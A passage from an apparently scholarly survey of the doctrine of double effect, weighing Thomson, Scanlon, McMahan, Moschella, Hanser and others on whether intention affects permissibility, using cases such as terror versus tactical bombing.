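A defender of double effect can agree that Alfred may give his wife the stuff and still say that he may not give it to her in order to kill her. Markoč, using Wedgwood's terms, calls giving her the stuff a *thin act*, because this description leaves out the intention, and giving it to her in order to kill her a *thick act*, because this description includes it. A few thick acts have names, such as lying, which is saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. Without that intention, the same words might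 be a prank or part of a novel. Most thick acts, such as turning a trolley in order to save five people, have no name.

Thomson marks the same distinction with hyphens. She says some people will want to allow Alfred to give-his-wife-the-stuff but not to give-his-wife-the-stuff-to-kill-her. She thinks it would be odd to tell him this, but admits that an odd remark can still be true. This admission is surprising because it comes directly after the story of the pilot, which relies on how odd similar advice sounds.

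### Thomson's puzzle

Thomson then raises a puzzle about combining the two verdicts. Some people accept an inference of this form:

- If X did α, X would in fact do β.
- X may not do β.
- So X may not do α.

Let α be Alfred's giving his wife the stuff, and let β be his giving it to her in order to kill her. Alfred wants her dead, so if he did α, he would do β. Anyone who accepts the inference and forbids β must therefore forbid α too, and his wife will die for lack of the cure. Thomson thinks we have to accept that Alfred may give her the stuff. If she is right, anyone who accepts the inference must also accept that he may give it to her in order to kill her.

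Thomson thinks the inference is mistaken, although she takes no stand on it in the article. The puzzle therefore cannot be her own reason for rejecting double effect. It is a problem only for defenders of double effect who accept the inference. Those who reject it can say that Alfred may do the thin act but not the thick one.

The inference has some appeal. Suppose a woman asks a friend to drive her home after a party. If he agreed, he could stay sober, but he would in fact drink and then drive. An actualist, who judges each option by what the agent would in fact do, will conclude that the friend ought to refuse. According to *possibilism*, we should judge each option by what the agent could do, so the friend ought to agree and stay sober.

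The table applies both views to Alfred on the assumptions that he may not give his wife the stuff in order to kill her, that he could give it to her in order to save her, and that giving it to her would burden him little enough that he owes it to her.

| What Alfred might do | Possibilism | Actualism |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to her to save her | Permissible | Permissible |
| Give it to her to kill her | Impermissible | Impermissible |
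| Give it to her (the thin act) | Permissible, because he could do it to save her | Impermissible, because he would do it to kill her |
| Keep it from her | Impermissible, because he could save her | Permissible, because he may not give it to her |

The actualist verdict is hard to believe. It implies that Alfred may give his wife the medicine in order to save her but may not give it to her, even though he cannot do the first without doing the second. It also implies that, because of his malice, he lacks a duty that a kinder husband would have.

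An actualist can avoid this result by giving intention less weight. If Alfred gives his wife the stuff, he acts on a murderous intention but she lives. If he doesn't, she dies, which is surely worse. In his moderate version of double effect, Wedgwood claims only that bringing about something bad is worse when one intends it. This may not apply to Alfred, because he would not bring about anything bad. His case tests the wider idea that a bad intention can make an act wrong even if the act does only good.

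Possibilism implies that Alfred may give his wife her medicine, but not that he may give it for his actual reason. This has an awkward result, since Alfred could be told that he may give her the medicine, do so, and still act impermissibly. But the friend at the party could likewise be told that he ought to drive the woman home, and then do it drunk.

### The options Alfred has

McMahan gives a possibilist answer. He says that Alfred may not give his wife the stuff intending to kill her, but may give it to her with an acceptable intention. If it is inexpensive and has no better use, he may even be required to do so. What Alfred may do "depends on what his options are, not on what he is willing to do". Refusing to do what he ought does not make it permissible for him to do the best of the things he is willing to do, all of which may be impermissible.

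Philosophers disagree over what double effect requires of someone who would act for a wrongful reason. Markoč reports that Thomas Hurka interprets the doctrine as requiring that person not to act at all, even if a great deal of good is lost. Many defenders instead take it to require the person to act, but not for that reason. The stricter interpretation implies the actualist verdict on Alfred, and it is the one that Thomson's example counts against.

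Alfred's case is an imperfect test, however, because he is wrong about what he has bought. McMahan points out that as long as Alfred thinks it is poison, no morally acceptable reason for giving it to his wife is accessible to him. A loving husband who reasonably made the same mistake would have no such reason accessible to him either. McMahan expects Thomson to say that the loving husband may also give it to his wife, because Thomson thinks that beliefs, like intentions, do not affect permissibility.

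McMahan denies that there is a single answer, because he accepts more than one standard of permissibility. Either husband may give his wife the cure relative to the facts, but neither may relative to their beliefs, however good his motive. So someone who answers "surely yes" about Alfred might be responding to the fact that the substance is a cure, without any view about intention.

Alfred could perhaps correct his mistake by reading the label. But he wants his wife dead, so he would then lose his reason for giving her the stuff. He could read the label and still give her the stuff, which would save her, but if he read it he would in fact let her die. A possibilist can say that he ought to read it, while an actualist who cares about his wife should hope that he doesn't.

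### Intentions that someone else could have

FitzPatrick avoids these difficulties by setting aside what Alfred believes and wants. His distinction between types of act and tokens lets him ask whether there is a justification for a type of act, such as bombing a munitions plant, rather than what the person performing it on one occasion has in mind. His formulation, quoted in Frugé's *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (2019), is that an act is permissible if it serves a sufficiently worthy end that someone could pursue in this way without intending anything illicit as a means.

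The argument for this version starts from the premise that a justification for an act is adequate only if a good and well-informed person could act on it without acting badly. People usually act badly if they aim at serious harm to the innocent, whether as an end or as a means. So a proposed justification is usually inadequate if nobody could act on it without aiming at such harm.

A good and well-informed husband could give the stuff to his wife to cure her, so Alfred may give it to her even though he is neither good nor well informed. Similarly, a good pilot could bomb the munitions plant for its military value, so the raid is permissible whoever flies it. But if the only benefit of a raid on the children's hospital alone is that the deaths would terrorize the enemy, no pilot could carry it out for that benefit without aiming at the deaths.

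On this version, McMahan's terror bomber may drop his bombs if the tactical bomber may, which is a serious drawback for anyone who is sure that the terror bomber acts impermissibly. FitzPatrick thus agrees with Thomson that the intention a particular pilot would act with is irrelevant. He disagrees with her about whether one can explain which raids are justified without considering intentions.

His verdicts are close to those of Scanlon's rule about military advantage. But he can explain why an army may not count the benefits of terrorizing civilians, which critics thought Scanlon had excluded arbitrarily. No good person could fight for those benefits without aiming at civilian deaths. This explanation assumes that someone who aims at deaths acts worse than someone who accepts them as a side effect, which Bennett doubted.

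Frugé argues that the appeal to possible intentions leads to a contradiction. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a lethal dose of morphine to kill him. On this version, the injection is permissible because some doctor could have given it only to relieve pain. But if a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, Frugé thinks a possible bad intention should be enough to make it impermissible. Some doctor could have given the injection to kill the patient, since this one did. The same injection would then be both permissible and impermissible.

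A defender therefore has to explain why possible good intentions count and possible bad ones don't. Frugé says the explanation can't be that the good ones are closer to what actually happened, since the doctor's bad intention is real and the good one belongs to an imaginary colleague. He sees no moral reason to favor good intentions either. If a good person's possible reasons can justify an act, a bad person's possible reasons should be able to do the opposite, which Frugé calls an "anti-justification".

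But permission does seem to be one-sided in this way. A teacher may fail a student if the student's exam was bad enough, even if another teacher might have failed the same exam out of spite. Someone could do almost anything out of spite, so if possible bad intentions made acts impermissible, hardly anything would be permitted.

Frugé also suggests that possible bad intentions point to moral reasons against an act. A pilot's possible intention to kill the children does point to their deaths, which are a reason against the raid. But the proportionality requirement already counts those deaths. The intention adds a further reason only if intending the deaths itself counts against the raid, and this version of double effect denies that a particular pilot's intention does.

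### Scanlon's argument that nobody chooses what to see as a reason

If the pilot's own intention is to matter, defenders have to say that he could have had a better one. Scanlon denies this in *Moral Dimensions*. He imagines a woman who could save a man's life. She hates him and would be glad to see him dead, but if he died now, his money would go to her opponent in a bitter political contest, who would spend it on his campaign. So she saves the man.

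Clearly she may save him. Scanlon expects defenders of double effect to say that she should have saved him for the right reason. He objects that she did not have this option. In his view, we can ask what is permissible only about alternatives an agent can choose between. She can choose whether to save the man, but she can't choose to see his need as a reason for saving him.

Scanlon compares seeing something as a reason with believing something. Markoč illustrates the comparison with a gunman who will shoot you unless you believe that the First World War began in 1918. You would have an excellent reason to want this belief, but you couldn't adopt it just by deciding to. You might cause yourself to have it by taking a drug, getting someone to hypnotize you, or reading nothing but conspiracy books, but that is not the same as choosing to believe it. Scanlon says that a person can likewise try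 to get herself to see something as a reason, but cannot simply choose to see it as one.

He grants that people have to decide whether something is a reason. But this decision is a judgment, and he thinks it lacks the "free play" of a choice. Someone can choose between two courses of action if there are good enough reasons for each. But if she sees several reasons for the same act, she can't pick one as the reason she is acting on without first changing her mind about whether the others count.

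Markoč reconstructs the argument in more steps, but it depends on three claims:

1. Morality can require, permit or forbid someone to act for one reason rather than another only if that person can choose to do so.
2. Nobody can choose what to believe, so nobody can choose to believe that something is a reason for acting.
3. If people cannot choose to believe that something is a reason, they cannot choose to act for one reason rather than another.

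It would follow that morality never requires, permits or forbids acting for one reason rather than another. This would be the general argument that Scanlon was not sure he could find in 2000, and it would not depend on anyone's reactions to cases about bombers or doctors.

Claim 1 relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can be required to run as fast as a cheetah to reach a drowning child. Markoč also thinks that a person can be required to do something only if they are able not to do it. For thick acts, this means that a person can be required to act for a certain reason only if they could have done the same thing, but not for that reason.

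### Acceptable reasons and the indifferent bystander

McMahan replies that the rescuer does not need a better reason. Keeping money out of an opponent's campaign by permissible means is not wrong, and saving a man's life is permissible. People who refrain from stealing only because they fear prison do not act for the best reason either, but they do nothing wrong. Double effect forbids acting for a wrongful reason but does not require acting for the best one, so it does not forbid this rescue.

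This undermines Scanlon's example but not his argument, as McMahan recognizes. Someone may be unable to see the force of an acceptable reason, just as they may be unable to see the force of the best one. But it is hard to find a rescue that makes the point clearly. If the woman saved the man so that she could torture him later, her reason would be wrongful, but she would also be planning a further crime. The terror bomber and the vengeful doctor are better examples, because their intentions are wrongful but need not lead to additional harm.

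McMahan then tries to show that the argument proves too much. Suppose a woman can save a stranger's life by making a trivial sacrifice. She doesn't care about the stranger, and saving him would not bring her gratitude or a better reputation. The only reason to do so is that the stranger will otherwise die, and she does not see the force of this reason. If she cannot choose to see it, and if people always act for some reason, it seems that she cannot choose to save him. On Scanlon's view of permissibility, it would then not be wrong for her to let him die, but nobody should accept that her indifference excuses her.

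According to Markoč, Scanlon has said in correspondence that he does not assume people can act only for reasons. If people can act for no reason, the woman could save the stranger for no reason, so she can still be required to do it. McMahan quotes Scanlon as saying that "any action is guided by some aim", which suggests the opposite, although perhaps one can have an aim without seeing any reason for it.

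Either way, this reply makes it harder for Scanlon to resist double effect. If people can act without a reason, then someone who sees only a wrongful reason for an act can still do it without acting for that reason. Kolodny argues that morality can require this. A person who sees no reason for a rescue except his own interest may be required to carry it out, but not for that reason, even if he would then be acting irrationally. This ability would be enough for double effect, which requires only that people can avoid acting for wrongful reasons.

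Kolodny's requirement is strange, and Markoč thinks it is more natural to tell such a person that he should have known better. McMahan similarly thinks we condemn the indifferent woman for not having thought hard enough, when she was capable of thinking and would eventually have seen the reason. In his view, we do not blame her for failing to choose, in a moment of free play, to see the stranger's life as important. McMahan finds no argument in Scanlon for why permissibility should depend on what people can choose rather than on what they can decide.

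### Choosing among reasons one already sees

Many people who act for a bad reason also recognize the good one. Suppose the man who rescues a child for praise also thinks that the child's life is worth saving, but cares less about it. Markoč and several other critics of Scanlon hold that he can choose to act for the child's sake. It would not be irrational for him to do so, provided he takes the child's life to be a sufficient reason for the rescue.

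Scanlon would deny that the rescuer can choose this while he still thinks praise counts in favor of the rescue. Pruss (2020), in *reasons as construals*, restates Scanlon's argument as two claims: I have no choice about which reasons I take myself to have, and if I act rationally, I act for all the reasons for the act that I take myself to have. Pruss objects that "reasons I take myself to have" does not mean quite the same thing in both claims. In the first, such reasons are like beliefs.

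If taking myself to have a reason is just believing that I have it, I don't seem always to act for every such reason. A judge may notice that the sentence the law requires will also hurt a man she dislikes, and may even feel that this counts in the sentence's favor. She can still pass the sentence because the law requires it, and refuse to let her dislike influence her. But if the reasons I take myself to have are only the ones that move me, it is no longer obvious that I can't choose them.

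Scanlon might answer that the judge has concluded that her dislike is not a good reason, and that this conclusion is a judgment, not a choice. That may be true of her, but people are often less consistent. A man can go on believing that he has some reason to take revenge and still resolve not to act on it. If his resolution is up to him, then the reason for which he acts is also, to some extent, up to him.

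Markoč also thinks Scanlon relies on too narrow an idea of choice. People do not choose their beliefs in the sense of picking one from a set, as they might pick a flavor of ice cream. But they can look for evidence, weigh it, and change their minds. Someone who believes the earth is flat cannot drop the belief at will, but we still say that he ought to know better. Markoč thinks the same kind of control is enough for people's reasons for acting to be subject to moral requirements.

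The man who wants praise could try the same excuse by saying he was convinced praise was the only reason to save the child, so he could not have acted for any other. Markoč would answer that the man should never have become convinced of this. An ordinary adult can see that a child's life matters, just as a skilled basketball player who misses an easy shot was able to make it. Alec Walen, another of Scanlon's critics, thinks that a person who gave no weight to a child's death would be close to a sociopath.

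### When there is no time to change one's mind

W. D. Ross raised a difficulty for this reply long before Scanlon's book. He argued that nobody can produce a motive in himself "at a moment's notice". A person who lacks a good motive can direct his attention and behave in ways that may give him that motive later. So he may have a duty to cultivate it, but he cannot have a duty to act from it now.

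Markoč answers that people can often do more at a given moment than they actually do. He thinks the relevant question is whether someone had enough time before acting to develop the ability we expect of a normal adult. The man at the pond may have had only seconds to save the child, but he had his whole life to learn that death is bad and that one should prevent it when doing so requires very little sacrifice.

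This is a good reason to criticize him, but less clearly a reason to think the better option is open to him now. A duty to have become a kinder person concerns the past. Suppose that, through his own fault, the man is now unable to care about the child, and he asks what he may do in the next ten seconds. Telling him that he should have lived differently doesn't help him decide. He can save the child for the sake of praise or let the child drown, and obviously he should save the child.

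Markoč accepts that his answer does not cover someone who never had the ability to see a better reason, since such a person cannot be required to act for one. McMahan's distinction between what Alfred could do and what he is willing to do does not help in such a case, because the agent has no better option to refuse. So the claim that the agent could have acted for a better reason is true of most adults most of the time, but not of everyone. But Scanlon's conclusion is about all agents, so if even some people can choose the reasons they act for, his argument does not show that intention is always irrelevant.

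Cavanaugh thinks Scanlon should not have drawn a general conclusion from such a defective agent. Scanlon's own contractualism assumes that people are suitably motivated, and defenders of double effect may likewise assume that agents can respond to good reasons. Cavanaugh would still tell the woman who hates the man to save him, even for the wrong reason. He says she would then act both "permissibly and wrongly".

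This advice is sensible, but it is close to Scanlon's position. If her act is permissible, what is wrong with it must be something other than impermissibility, and Scanlon already says that she acts permissibly but for a bad reason. A defender of the view that intention affects permissibility has to say that her act is impermissible, and should add that leaving the man to die would be worse.

### Why blame would not need the same choice

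Cavanaugh and Markoč both accuse Scanlon of applying a double standard. Scanlon holds that people can be to blame for attitudes they do not control. Cavanaugh asks why a lack of control should protect the act, but not the agent, from criticism.

Markoč develops this objection with an example by Harry Frankfurt. A neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him kill Smith if Jones is about to decide not to. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so the chip never activates. Many philosophers, including Scanlon, conclude that Jones can be blameworthy even though he could not have done otherwise. Markoč asks why Jones's actual reasons, if they are enough to make him blameworthy, could not also be enough to make an act impermissible.

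Scanlon can reasonably answer that the two judgments have different purposes. Judgments of permissibility help people choose among their options, whereas blame responds to attitudes that can be hurtful even if the person could not have had different ones. But this answer assumes Scanlon's view of what permissibility is for, so it will not persuade Cavanaugh, who thinks that a defective agent produces defective acts.

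Markoč also argues that Scanlon's view would make it impossible to forbid lying. Suppose Smith envies Jones's happy marriage and falsely tells him that his wife is unfaithful. If morality never forbids thick acts, it cannot forbid Smith to say this in order to deceive. Yet Smith might be allowed to say the same words as a prank, if Jones loves pranks and would be glad to learn it was one.

But a prank differs from a lie in more than its intention. A prankster will soon tell Jones the truth, whereas a liar will leave him believing that his wife has betrayed him. A rule against leaving people with harmful false beliefs could forbid the lie and permit the prank without mentioning Smith's intention. Markoč objects that such a rule would not treat lying as a distinct kind of wrong. That may be a loss for moral theory, but the rule would still protect Jones from the lie.

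Scanlon's argument seems weakest in the case that matters most to double effect. The terror bomber may know that destroying the facility would help to win the war, and even regard this as a good reason for the raid, but still have chosen to bomb in order to cause terror. McMahan says that such a person can think about the reasons for bombing and then decide whether to fight as a tactical bomber or a terror bomber, so he could comply if told to choose the military aim. It is less obvious what this choice would consist of, since he would make the same movements and kill the same children either way.

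## Intention as part of the plan the agent chooses

By the time a pilot is over his target, he may have nothing left to decide except whether to drop his bombs. When he planned the raid, he decided what it was for and how each step would contribute. Some defenders of double effect treat the doctrine as a guide to choosing plans. If they are right, a pilot can consider his intention while he decides, because it is part of the plan he is choosing, and he can identify it by examining the plan instead of himself.

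### What each plan commits a bomber to

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, described the psychology behind this idea in a 1987 book on intentions and plans. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his version of the two bombers, who, unlike McMahan's, have different targets. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school, and the tactical bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school.

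On Bratman's account, intending a result involves a commitment that merely wanting it does not. This commitment has three roles. The person has to work out how to achieve the result, rule out plans that would conflict with it, and try to bring it about, adjusting to changes along the way. Roughley notes in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* that Bratman treats these roles partly as norms of rationality, so that someone who intends a result but takes no interest in how to achieve it is making a mistake.

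The terror bomber therefore has to find out when the children are in school and which bombs will bring down the building. If the children move to another school, he has to change his target. The tactical bomber expects the children to die but has no such problems to solve.

Suppose each man also considers moving some troops, which would help the war effort but would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. The terror bomber has a reason not to move the troops, because an evacuation would ruin his plan. The tactical bomber has no such reason, because he can destroy the plant just as well when the school is empty.

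This difference does not depend on how either man feels. Moschella gives the example of a spy who, with deep regret, kills his girlfriend because she has discovered who he is. He still intends her death, because his plan requires it.

Roughley argues that the tactical bomber intends both the destruction of the plant and the deaths of the children, because he thinks he cannot have one without the other and so chooses them as a package. Bratman denies that the bomber intends the deaths even as part of a package, because he would not try to kill the children if he could destroy the plant without doing so. Roughley replies that the bomber could drop the package if he had that option, but until then he intends all of it. Roughley still distinguishes what the bomber aims at from what he only accepts. People aim at the part of a package that they think justifies choosing the whole. For example,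 a woman may want a foreign party to win an election because it would reduce poverty, although she expects it to repress people too. She accepts the repression but does not hope for it.

### Examining the plan

*Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney 2006) treats double effect as a principle for telling permissible plans from impermissible ones. A standard test counts a part of a plan as a means if it helps cause the end or a step toward it. By this test, the children's deaths are a means in the terror bomber's plan but not in the tactical bomber's.

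The same test applies outside war. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. The manufacturer's plan would succeed just as well if nobody died. Under double effect, those deaths do not make it wrong to produce the vaccine if the benefit to public health is large enough. Producing it could still be wrong for other reasons, for instance if the manufacturer exploits its staff.

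Anyone who knows the plan can apply this test, including the pilot's commander, and *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) tries to put it in a form that a program can check. When Thomson's pilot asks for advice, his advisers can tell him to adopt a plan that works by destroying the factory and to reject any plan that works by killing the children. He can compare the two plans as he would compare two routes to the target.

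Amir Saemi offers a related answer to Thomson in *Intention and permissibility* (2009). Following Anscombe, he points out that people often state their intention by giving a wider description of what they are doing. A man spooning leaves into a pot might say he is making tea, and a pilot flying over enemy territory might say he is attacking an arms factory. Saemi sees nothing odd in the pilot considering his intention, since he only has to ask what larger undertaking his flight belongs to and whether that undertaking can justify the deaths.

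Treating intention as part of the plan works well for someone who is still choosing a plan or has written one down, but less well for someone with mixed purposes. In two of Moschella's cases, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, a local politician whose policies you think are harmful. In the first case you divert it only to save the five. In the second, you also do so to get rid of the politician. The movements are the same, and so is the part of the plan that saves the five. You could ask yourself whether anything you were trying to achieve would fail if the politician got off the track in time. That is a sensible question about your plan, but only you can answer it, and only by looking inward.

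The problem of closeness also affects this test. Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead. Delaney replies that the bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so the killing is still a step in his plan. A case from Mark Johnston is harder. An enemy in an impregnable fortress will surrender if its screens show nuclear explosions over civilian targets, so its opponents need the explosions but not the deaths. Delaney suggests, following Philippa Foot, that exploding a nuclear weapon over people is so close to killing them that a rational person cannot intend only the explosion. He admits that nobody has given a precise and useful standard of closeness. Moschella accepts narrow descriptions of what an agent intends. In her view, someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley does not intend his death, but the push is wrong because it is unfair to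 him. *Plans and their Accomplishment* leaves the question of what counts as a means to a theory of intention. Until such a theory is settled, a pilot who wants to go ahead can describe his steps in whatever way suits him.

### Choosing a proposal for action

Moschella's defense comes from the "new natural law" theory of Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. According to this theory, practical reason directs people towards certain basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, and it is always wrong to choose to damage or destroy one of them. To choose is to adopt a *proposal for action*, which includes an end and the means the person believes are necessary to achieve it.

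She gives several reasons why the strictest rules should apply to what is in the proposal. One is that choices shape the person who makes them. Grisez holds that someone who intends to kill accepts being a killer as part of who he is, whereas someone who only foresees a death need not. Another is that people fully control what they choose, while the effects of their acts also depend on outside causes and other people.

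This is also the basis of Moschella's reply to Scanlon. She says that nobody can identify an act, in the morally relevant sense, without knowing which proposal the agent adopted. Suppose a woman is about to shoot an attacker. She might adopt the proposal to kill him, which would save her life and rid the community of a dangerous criminal, or the proposal to disable him so that she can escape. Moschella would call the first act homicide and the second self-defense, even if the attacker dies either way. Someone deciding what to do must choose between these proposals, so intention belongs to the deliberative use of principles as well as the critical use. Moschella accuses Scanlon of assuming that intention is irrelevant when he confines it to the critical use.

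Moschella's reply shows that natural lawyers can consistently use intention to guide decisions, but not that Scanlon is wrong, because he would reject her way of identifying acts. She recognizes that double effect "stands or falls" with a broader theory of this kind, a theory she does not try to prove in the article.

Her reasons are also less convincing outside that theory. Scanlon could agree that choosing to kill makes someone a worse person and still ask why this affects what that person may do. And a pilot has as much control over whether he drops bombs that he expects to kill children as over whether he aims at their deaths. In both cases, he can't control whether the bombs go off.

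### Acting on a good inference

Matthew Hanser's *Permissibility and Practical Inference* (2005) connects intention and permissibility without relying on natural law. In Hanser's view, as Saemi reports it, an act embodies a practical inference, which is reasoning from considerations to doing something. The agent acts permissibly if and only if those considerations justify the act and no moral consideration defeats or undermines the justification.

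Hanser distinguishes *adjectival* judgments, about whether a type of act is permissible, from *adverbial* judgments, about whether a particular person acts permissibly in doing it. Closing a door to keep the cold off a baby is permissible, but someone who slams it hard enough to wake the baby acts impermissibly in closing it. Saemi thinks many critics of double effect confuse the two kinds of judgment. They argue plausibly that intention does not affect which types of act are permissible, then conclude that it does not affect whether anyone acts permissibly.

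On this account, intention can affect what an agent may do without the agent having to examine his own intentions. Suppose a pilot reasons that a plant supplies the enemy's army, that destroying it will shorten the war, and that this is enough to justify the expected deaths of children. If he bombs the plant for these reasons, and they are good enough, he acts permissibly. He has thought only about the plant, the war and the children. A terror bomber reasons that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy, and defenders of double effect hold that this cannot justify the raid.

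Saemi objects that the account makes any harmless or even beneficial act impermissible if someone does it for a bad enough reason. On this account, the man who sticks pins into a voodoo doll would act impermissibly, as would Alfred when he gives his wife the cure.

Saemi suggests, as a compromise, that people act impermissibly if what they intentionally do fits a forbidden description, unless they are also intentionally doing something that justifies it. On this view, a man who maliciously burns his neighbor's cornfield acts impermissibly even if the burned strip happens to save the town from a forest fire, because he did not save the town intentionally. Alfred acts permissibly because he is not killing his wife.

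Saemi also wants to condemn the terror bomber, but he rejects the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. He thinks both bombers kill the civilians intentionally, but only the tactical bomber also intentionally does something that justifies the killing. This principle rules out the raid in Saemi's example because his terror bomber knows of no military advantage in destroying the factory. But McMahan's terror bomber destroys the military facility on purpose and may know how valuable it is, so Saemi's principle seems to permit that raid.

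In *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning*, Hlobil further weakens the connection between permissibility and the agent's actual reasons. He holds that an act is permissible if a good practical inference leading to it is available to the agent. McMahan's terror bomber presumably has one, since he could reason from the value of destroying the facility. If so, he is permitted to drop his bombs even though he reasons from something else. His own reasoning counts against him only under Hanser's stricter requirement that the agent actually act on the good inference.

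### Resolutions made in advance

People sometimes also need to consult their intentions because they cannot trust their judgment at the moment of decision. *We don't torture* (Holton 2017) compares moral temptation with dieting. It cites research in which dieters who planned to immediately freeze any leftovers lost more weight than those who only had the goal of losing weight. The benefit disappeared if they added "because I want to remain slim" to the plan. According to Holton, thinking about the reason led them to reconsider and find an excuse to eat the leftovers. He admits that there is much less evidence about moral temptation.

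Holton's main example is the torture of detainees by the United States after 2001. On a charitable reading, officials convinced themselves that they faced a new kind of enemy and that the old rules did not apply. Government lawyers defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was like the pain of organ failure or death. Holton thinks a resolution never to torture would have served these officials better than weighing each case on its merits.

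Someone who relies on a resolution has to look inward in two ways. First, a resolution is itself an intention, and people may have to examine their present motives to tell whether they are keeping it. Second, Holton argues that the resolution must mention intention in its content. A resolution to treat detainees as well as circumstances permit leaves too much room for excuses. A ban on waterboarding encourages interrogators to invent other methods, and a ban on causing any pain would rule out some necessary medical care. Officials need a resolution against torture, which is something people do intentionally.

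This is a good answer to anyone who says that moral deliberation should only look outward. But a resolution could get all its value from something else. If people resolve not to torture because they would otherwise talk themselves into terrible acts, the resolution matters only because it prevents those acts. Holton accepts that the practical advantages of resolutions do not show that intention affects permissibility.

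He also argues that intention is part of many moral concepts, including murder, theft and torture. He doubts that one can separate a murder into a killing and an intention and then judge the killing alone. So he thinks both sides are wrong to hold an act fixed and vary only the intention. But he expects intention to matter little to permissibility where no settled concept of this sort applies, such as in euthanasia and the ethics of war. His argument therefore offers little support for condemning McMahan's terror bomber.

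### Plans with the same results

Plans usually affect what people do, and critics can use this to explain why a terror bomber's plan is worse. If he holds back his troops to prevent an evacuation, children die who could have escaped, and their lives are a strong reason against holding the troops back. Moschella observes that a tactical bomber will look for a time when fewer civilians are around and choose a more accurate bomb if he has one. Scanlon's rule already requires him to keep the harm as small as he can. So a pilot choosing between the plans has a good reason to reject the terror bomber's because it is more dangerous, which makes intention relevant only derivatively.

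Moschella anticipates this answer and says that her point is not about probable outcomes. She thinks what matters is that the tactical bomber is not aiming at the deaths, as the precautions show. Testing her claim requires a case in which the pilots' conduct does not differ. Suppose there is no chance of an evacuation, and each pilot will fly the same route and drop one bomb at the same moment.

Even then, the pilots can plan differently for unexpected events. The tactical bomber plans to turn back if the facility has already been destroyed, and to go ahead if the hospital is empty. The terror bomber plans to do the opposite in each case. A terror bomber who decides to become a tactical bomber can therefore change the conditions under which he would call off the raid, not just repeat a new purpose to himself.

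Roughley recalls that Pascal accused the Jesuits of making almost any act permissible by redirecting the agent's intention. Treating intention as part of the agent's plan partly answers this objection. A pilot who says he is now aiming at the facility, but would still follow the children to another school, has not changed his plan.

But according to double effect, a pilot who really changed his plan would make an impermissible raid permissible without changing anything that happens. Holton thinks nobody can make an act permissible just by forming the right intention. A defender of double effect has to accept that a person sometimes can, provided the new intention is sincere.

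Instructions about what to do in other circumstances matter mainly because those circumstances might arise. If both pilots know that those circumstances will not arise, the children are in equal danger from each, and the pilots differ only in what they would count as success. The account of plans explains how someone could respond to a moral reason not to aim at the deaths, but it does not show that there is such a reason. Bratman said that he was mainly interested in the psychology, not the moral principle.

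In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci asks why the terror bomber would choose his plan at all. If both bombers have the same beliefs about what the raid will cause, the terror bomber also knows that destroying the facility will help to win the war. Di Nucci suggests that the terror bomber's unwarranted choice to kill the children may explain the moral difference between the two men without appealing to double effect. But in McMahan's case this choice does not lead to more deaths. If it makes the raid impermissible, that seems to be because the bomber aims at the deaths, as defenders of double effect believe.

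### Whether the good result depends on the harm

Other philosophers ask how the good result would come about, rather than what the agent plans. Howard Nye defended a version of this approach in 2013. Under *objective double effect*, the question is whether the good result depends on the harm, whatever the agent intends. A pilot can answer this by finding out about the factory, the hospital and the enemy, so Thomson's objection about looking inward does not apply.

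Thomson dismissed a doctrine concerned only with "sheer causal order". Such a doctrine would condemn the pilot in her example who happens to win because of the children's deaths. Roughley points out that, bizarrely, it would have permitted the same raid if the children had died and the raid had achieved nothing. He concludes that the traditional condition against achieving good by means of harm must refer to what the agent takes to be a means. Read this way, the condition adds nothing to the requirement that the agent not intend the harm.

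An objective version of the test can avoid these results. On this version, the raid is permissible if the benefits the pilot has reason to expect beforehand justify it, not counting any that would come about only through the children's deaths. This test resembles Scanlon's rule about military advantage, and like that rule it gives the same verdict on both of McMahan's pilots.

A conscientious pilot who uses this test will usually end up with the tactical bomber's plan, because destroying the facility is the only benefit he has allowed himself to count. The objective version and the version about plans differ on a pilot who knows that destroying the facility is enough to justify the raid, but bombs it in order to kill the children. He must change his plan or stay on the ground under the version about plans, but may go ahead with his plan under the objective version.

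## Whom a bad intention wrongs, and what others should do about it

A pilot can plan a raid as a tactical bomber or as a terror bomber. If the same children will die either way, he needs a reason to prefer the first plan. Some defenders of double effect look for that reason in the agent, and others in what he owes the people he harms.

### The agent's part in the harm

Wedgwood holds that the more involved someone is in bringing about a bad consequence, the stronger the reason against the act. On his view, a person who aims at a death is much more involved in it than a person who only foresees it. The same idea might explain why killing someone seems worse than letting them die. But Markoč objects that Wedgwood does not explain why this kind of involvement should matter so much when the consequence is the same.

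Moschella's point that choices shape character is also an agent-centered answer. Markoč agrees that people may have reason to become better, but he doubts that a flaw of character counts against an act that is otherwise permissible. Suppose an employer believes that some races are inferior but never lets this belief affect whom he hires. He should get rid of the belief, but nobody has a reason to stop him from hiring in the meantime.

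Thomas Nagel suggested more specifically in 1986 that evil ought to repel us, but someone who aims at harm lets evil guide him. He compared this to swimming "head-on against the normative current". The comparison fits Bratman's terror bomber, who would hold back troops to keep the children in danger. But Nagel saw that his explanation might apply only to people who want harm for its own sake. Markoč adds the case of a doctor whose chemotherapy has to damage some of a patient's organs to destroy a cancer. The doctor may continue until the damage is done, and even intend it, without wronging the patient. The obvious difference from bombing is that the treatment is for the patient's own good, but that is a fact about the patient, not about the doctor's will.

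Another complaint about agent-centered answers is that they make the agent care more about his own purity than about the people in danger. Thomson says that treating morality as only a set of instructions for being virtuous is a kind of moral solipsism. The complaint is most serious when more people die because the agent keeps himself pure. Kamm (2004) points out in *Failures of Just War Theory* that terror bombing that ended a war quickly could kill fewer noncombatants than a long war against military targets. Someone who ruled out such bombing only to protect his pilots' characters would be letting more strangers die for that purpose. The complaint is weaker in a case like that of McMahan's terror bomber, because nobody else is worse off if he changes his aim.

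A defender can also reply that a rule may concern the agent's aims without requiring him to think about himself. A woman who refuses to lie to a friend is usually thinking about the friend, not her own record of honesty. Similarly, a pilot may refuse to aim at the children because their lives matter. This answers the charge of self-absorption. But if the children are the pilot's reason, then aiming at the factory instead should benefit them, or at least give them something he owes them.

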